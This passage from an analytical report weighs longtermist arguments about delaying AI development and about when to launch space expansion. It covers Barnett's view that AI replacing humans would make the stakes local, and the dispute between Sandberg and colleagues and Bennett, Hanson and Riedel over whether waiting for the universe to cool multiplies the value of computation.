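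The comparison with aircraft is limited because people can investigate a crash and improve the design, but nobody could do that after a failure that killed everyone. Barnett's examples therefore support learning from small failures more than they support haste when the first serious failure could cause human extinction.

Toby Tremlett, replying to Barnett on the EA Forum, points out that AI might not outlive us. Someone could use AI to develop a biological weapon that kills everyone before machines can maintain themselves. The power stations would then fail, and the AI would stop too. Tremlett thinks this is unlikely, but it would leave the cosmos as empty as if an asteroid had killed us.

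Another commenter, Denkenberger, accepted that AI might replace us but denied that this would make the stakes local, arguing that a universe run by AI would be very unlikely to have almost exactly the same value as one run by humans, and that even a tiny relative difference would outweigh the eight billion lives. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the loss of human control, and the benefit would then be some extra time on Earth. Denkenberger replied that this argument holds only if humans are certain to lose control eventually. If human control is significantly better, even a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping it permanently would leave the stakes astronomical.

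Some of Barnett's critics fear that AI systems would lack consciousness, so that a cosmos full of them would contain nothing of value. He sees no reason why only biological brains should produce moral value. Even if the critics were right, he says, they would still have to show that delay changes the far future permanently and predictably.

That demand is easier to meet because a year's delay loses so little. Suppose waiting a year had a one-in-a-million chance of permanently improving the future by a tenth of a per cent. The expected gain would be one part in a billion, more than five times the loss from expansion that year. But the same arithmetic applies to a one-in-a-million chance that waiting would make the future permanently worse, and Barnett doubts that anyone can tell which is more likely.

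## The view that waiting adds value

Sandberg and colleagues dispute the assumption, used so far in this report, that a galaxy has the same value whenever its settlers use it. They argue that energy spent in the far future could power up to 10³⁰ times as much computation as the same energy spent today, so a civilization that uses its resources early wastes nearly all of their value. They offer this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, since older civilizations may already have claimed their territory and gone dormant until the universe is colder. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer.

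### From temperature to computation

Sandberg and colleagues argue that producing almost anything worthwhile, such as happy minds or knowledge, involves processing information, so the amount of processing a stock of resources allows is a fair measure of what it could achieve. They don't claim that computation is good in itself, and they accept that their argument fails if energy can be turned into value without computing anything.

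Physics sets no minimum on the energy a computation uses up if every step is reversible, meaning that the earlier state can always be recovered from the later one. But stored bits go wrong over time, and correcting a bit means overwriting it, which is irreversible. Preparing blank memory is irreversible too. A long computation therefore has to keep erasing bits, however well designed the computer is.

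Landauer's principle sets the price of an erasure. The physicist Charles Bennett, Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, states it in terms of entropy, which measures how disordered a system is at the microscopic level. Erasing a bit removes some entropy from the memory, so at least as much has to appear somewhere else. If it goes into surroundings at temperature T as heat, the energy cost is at least

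E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The price is proportional to the temperature. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, puts it at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and a thirtieth of that at 10 K.

The coldest surroundings widely available are the cosmic microwave background, now at 2.7 K. Its temperature falls in inverse proportion to the scale factor, so it halves each time space doubles in size. It won't fall to zero, because in an accelerating universe the horizon that limits our reach also gives off a very faint radiation of its own, at a constant 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Sandberg and colleagues expect the background to sink to that floor in about 1.4 trillion years. (At Ord's doubling time of 12 billion years it would take about 1.2 trillion.)

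For one joule, the arithmetic is short:

| Temperature of the surroundings | Minimum cost of one erasure | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K, today | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 4 × 10²² |
| 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K, the floor | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 4 × 10⁵² |

At the second price, the mass-energy of the Earth would pay for more computation than the whole observable universe would at today's price.

The number of bit erasures possible per joule grows exponentially over time, so a civilization that started computing now and continued as the universe cooled would nearly waste all the energy it used before the end. The temperature eventually stops falling, so there is eventually a reason to stop waiting. Sandberg and colleagues also assume that a mature civilization would discount the future very little, and they note that people who were switched off for a trillion years would not experience the wait.

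All of this requires fuel that lasts through the wait. Mass does, but a civilization that could only collect starlight would wake long after every Sun-like star now shining had burned out.

### How much of the gain survives

The factor of 10³⁰ is a ceiling, and Sandberg and colleagues name several things that could keep a civilization well below it.

Quantum tunnelling is one limit on the benefit of waiting. A stored bit can flip because heat pushes it over an energy barrier or because it tunnels through, and cooling prevents only the first kind of error. For a memory built from the matter of a supercluster, they estimate that tunnelling becomes the main source of errors near 10⁻⁸ K, which the background should reach in about 270 billion years. Below that temperature, each erasure still takes less energy, but the number of errors stops falling. They suggest that the time when the background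 reaches this temperature might be a sensible one to begin computing.

Cold objects also lose heat very slowly. Radiated power is proportional to the fourth power of temperature, and by Garrett's figures, shedding one watt takes 11 square metres of radiator at 30 K and 425 square metres at 12 K. At 10⁻³⁰ K, a civilization the size of a supercluster would have to pause for about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure to cool down.

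Waiting that long may be impossible, because matter may decay. Protons last at least 10³⁴ years, but nobody knows whether they last forever. A civilization with a deadline would have to compute faster and therefore at a higher temperature. The penalty is mild because total computation grows only with the fourth root of the time available, so a deadline ten thousand times later allows just ten times as much.

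Sandberg and colleagues work through three cases in which a civilization uses up the ordinary matter of a supercluster. Their figures for power and running time imply a total of about 1.8 × 10⁶² joules. The first row below adds a fourth case, in which the civilization spends the same energy today.

| How the energy is used | Working temperature | Erasures | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, against today's background | 2.7 K | 7 × 10⁸⁴ | 1 |
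| Evenly, over 10³³ years | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| At the tunnelling limit | 10⁻⁸ K | 2 × 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| At the floor | about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10¹¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |

(They print 10⁸⁰ erasures for the second case, but their own figures for energy and temperature give about 10⁹⁰.) The third case, which they consider more realistic than the fourth, would take more than 10⁴⁴ years to run, so it works only if protons last far longer than their known minimum lifetime. A gain of a few hundred thousand from waiting is easier to defend than one of 10³⁰, and it would still be enormous.

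Some places to dump heat may already be colder than the cosmic background. A black hole with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K, and Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that the background won't get below that for another 520 billion years. In principle, a joule delivered to such a hole would be enough for some 10³⁹ bit erasures today. In practice, very little of the heat would go in, because heat at that temperature consists of waves several times longer than the hole is wide. According to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026), a black hole without charge or spin is also never colder than the cosmic horizon, which sets the lowest temperature the background will reach, although a hole with nearly the maximum charge or spin can be.

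### The reply: entropy can go somewhere else

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's principle but object to how the argument uses it. They say the argument assumes, without stating it, that the entropy from erasures has to go into the cosmic background. It can go into any matter that isn't yet as disordered as it could be.

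They describe the usable resource as negentropy, the difference between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any time, whatever the temperature of the sky.

The original paper contains no explicit model, so Bennett and colleagues built one in which waiting is beneficial. It has a memory that fills with errors, a machine that erases them, a cooling background, and a store of energy that can do a great deal of work but can hold almost no entropy. The entropy can therefore only go into the background, and putting it there takes less energy as the background cools. Bennett and colleagues object that this energy store is peculiar. Real matter can nearly always absorb entropy, and today's universe is full of hot things near cold things.

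Suppose a civilization owns two equal bodies, one at 400 K and one at 100 K, each with heat capacity C (the energy needed to warm it by one degree). An engine running on the heat flow between them can power the eraser, which pumps entropy from the memory into the colder body. No energy leaves, so the process ends when both reach the average temperature, 250 K. The number of bits it can erase is the total rise in the bodies' entropy, converted into bits:

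N = (C / k ln 2) · ln[(T₁ + T₂)² / 4T₁T₂]

With these temperatures the second logarithm is ln 1.5625, or 0.45. If C is 1,000 joules per kelvin, roughly the heat capacity of a kilogram of rock, N is about 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits. The formula doesn't include the background temperature, so N will be the same in a trillion years as it is today.

Bennett and colleagues don't deny that a cold sky is useful. Once the two bodies are both at 250 K they can do no more work on each other, but they are still warmer than the background, and an engine can run on that difference. Here patience pays. For a body of heat capacity C at temperature T_R, with the background at T, they derive

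N = (C / k ln 2) · (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

A civilization that runs this engine now cools its bodies to 2.7 K and then has almost nothing left to exploit. It could try to follow the background down, taking advantage of each small drop, but the yield of each step shrinks with the square of the drop, and in the limit of many tiny steps the total goes to zero. Applied to the two bodies, the formulas give:

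| Stage | Bits erased |
|---|---|
| Bodies even out at 250 K, at any date | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Then both cool to today's background | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |
| Or they wait, and cool to the final background | 2 × 10⁵⁸ |

Erasing the first 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits today reduces the final harvest by exactly that many bits, because all the energy is still there. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a blog post about the paper, Hanson compares this to a savings account with no "penalty for early withdrawal". The large loss comes from pushing entropy into the open sky while the sky is still warm.

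The reply therefore removes the reason to be dormant but leaves most of the multiplier in place. In this example, the late harvest is more than 10³² times larger than the gain from using the two bodies together. A civilization could stay active throughout and still collect that harvest if it kept its heat. Two warm rocks would need almost perfect insulation to do so, whereas cold hydrogen stores its energy for trillions of years unaided.

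Bennett and colleagues think the time to wait is even further off than this suggests. A civilization that had exhausted its own matter could build a large empty box and trap some of the background radiation inside it. The box is then a second, colder body, and entropy pushed into it stays under the civilization's control instead of escaping. The civilization could repeat this as long as it found more matter to build with. On their account, waiting adds value only when the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and that matter has settled to a single temperature.

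They also correct Sandberg and colleagues' claim that cooling a computer below its surroundings is wasteful. If the cooling is reversible, the negentropy used for it is recovered when the computer is allowed to warm up. The higher error rate of hot memory is therefore a reason to run computers cold, but not to wait for the universe to cool. Driving a computation forward quickly also creates a kind of friction, so each operation produces less entropy when it is given more time. Hanson concludes that a civilization that wants to compute slowly should start as soon as it can, rather than wait as the aestivation hypothesis proposes. He adds that it would need to stay active anyway to watch for attackers.

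Bennett and colleagues treat the background radiation as an infinite heat sink, but in an expanding universe a civilization can reach only a finite amount of it. They say this limit could undermine both the original argument and their rebuttal. They also leave aside the limits of insulation, the finite size of atoms, and how slowly anything would exchange heat with such thin radiation. They are unsure whether waiting would be worthwhile in a realistic cosmology, even when both conditions hold.

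Sandberg told them privately that their summary of his argument was fair and helped them build the model, though they warn readers not to take it as endorsed by him or his co-authors. None of the three seems to have published a reply. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on long-term problems, Sandberg still imagined people arranging to be woken in a trillion years, when the universe would suit them better. Recent authors treat the matter as unsettled. Garrett calls the case for aestivation disputed, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) mentions thermodynamic objections and the opportunities missed by waiting.

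Bennett and colleagues are right on the narrow point that erasing bits doesn't require a cold sky, which follows from the same physics that Sandberg and colleagues rely on. How much a civilization would still gain by waiting is much less certain.

### Why none of this favours a late launch

The two sides disagree about use delay, but both favor avoiding launch delay. Sandberg and colleagues describe a civilization that expands first and sleeps afterwards, and they note that an earlier start secures a larger volume. Bennett and colleagues add that, because any matter can store entropy, the cooling of the background is an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that is already inert.

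Nor does the multiplier change the share lost by leaving late. Suppose the reachable galaxies hold resources R, a year's delay loses ΔR of them, and waiting multiplies the worth of each unit by m. The relative loss is

mΔR / mR = ΔR / R

which is still about one part in five billion. In absolute terms the loss is m times larger, but so is everything that a catastrophe would destroy. Sandberg and colleagues say as much when they conclude that a long, cold future strengthens Bostrom's case for reducing risk early.

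The energy needed for the launch is also a weak objection. Energy used on a probe today can't be used later at the floor, but the launch would run on sunlight, most of which escapes into space anyway, and each galaxy it secures comes with the same multiplier.

When Sandberg and colleagues announced the paper on a forum, commenters made a related point. They argued that the stars' present losses still count, even if they are trivial compared with a gain of 10³⁰, and that a civilization would do better to collect stray stars and gas before going dormant.

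The multiplier would reduce what a civilization with limited ambitions loses by launching late. If the matter of one galaxy, used late enough, could satisfy everything its people want, they would lose nothing when other galaxies move out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues think such civilizations might be common, but warn that the strategy is risky if they have expansionist neighbours.

### If the results have to come together

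The cancellation fails when a galaxy's value depends on communication with other galaxies. For someone who values happy lives, a settled galaxy keeps its full value after it becomes isolated, because happiness matters even if no one elsewhere learns of it. But a civilization might value one shared body of knowledge or one enormous calculation, in which case a distant galaxy adds something only if its results get home.

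A craft has to reach each galaxy and a signal has to return, which Ord calculates would halve the radius of the useful region and leave about 2 billion galaxies. Even the nearest groups would have to send their results within about 150 billion years, before expansion cuts them off. By then the background will be 6,000 times colder than today, so a joule will power 6,000 times as much computation. Computation in the home galaxy can wait longer. After 500 billion years the background there will be roughly a billion times colder still, and the home galaxy alone might do as much computation as a billion galaxies that had to finish early.

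The comparison is even worse for most of those helpers, because farther galaxies have earlier deadlines. A galaxy at a comoving distance of 17.3/a billion light years has to transmit by the time space has grown by a factor of a. At 5 billion light years, that factor is only about 3.5. Averaged over the whole region, a joule spent just before the deadline achieves about three times as much as a joule spent today. Two billion galaxies would then contribute as much as 6 billion using their energy today.

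Whether that is a lot depends on how cold the hardware at home can get. If it stops at the tunnelling limit of 10⁻⁸ K, each home galaxy is worth as much as 270 million galaxies used today, and all the distant ones together add the equivalent of about 23 more home galaxies. That would be a substantial addition for a civilization based in the Local Group, which has only two large galaxies, but only a few per cent for one in a cluster of a thousand. If the hardware works down to the temperature floor, the distant galaxies add practically nothing, so there is almost no benefit in leaving in time to reach them.

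Distant matter could count again if settlers brought it home. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that settlers travelling at light speed could send back enough to increase a supercluster's mass about 2,700-fold, although the journeys would use up more than 90% of the matter they found. If only dense ordinary matter can power the trip, and not thin gas or dark matter, the yield is about a hundred times smaller. The matter would arrive in time for the cold era, so the full multiplier would apply to it. But it has to set off before expansion makes the return trip impossible, so a civilization that wanted everything in one place would have as much reason as any other to launch early.
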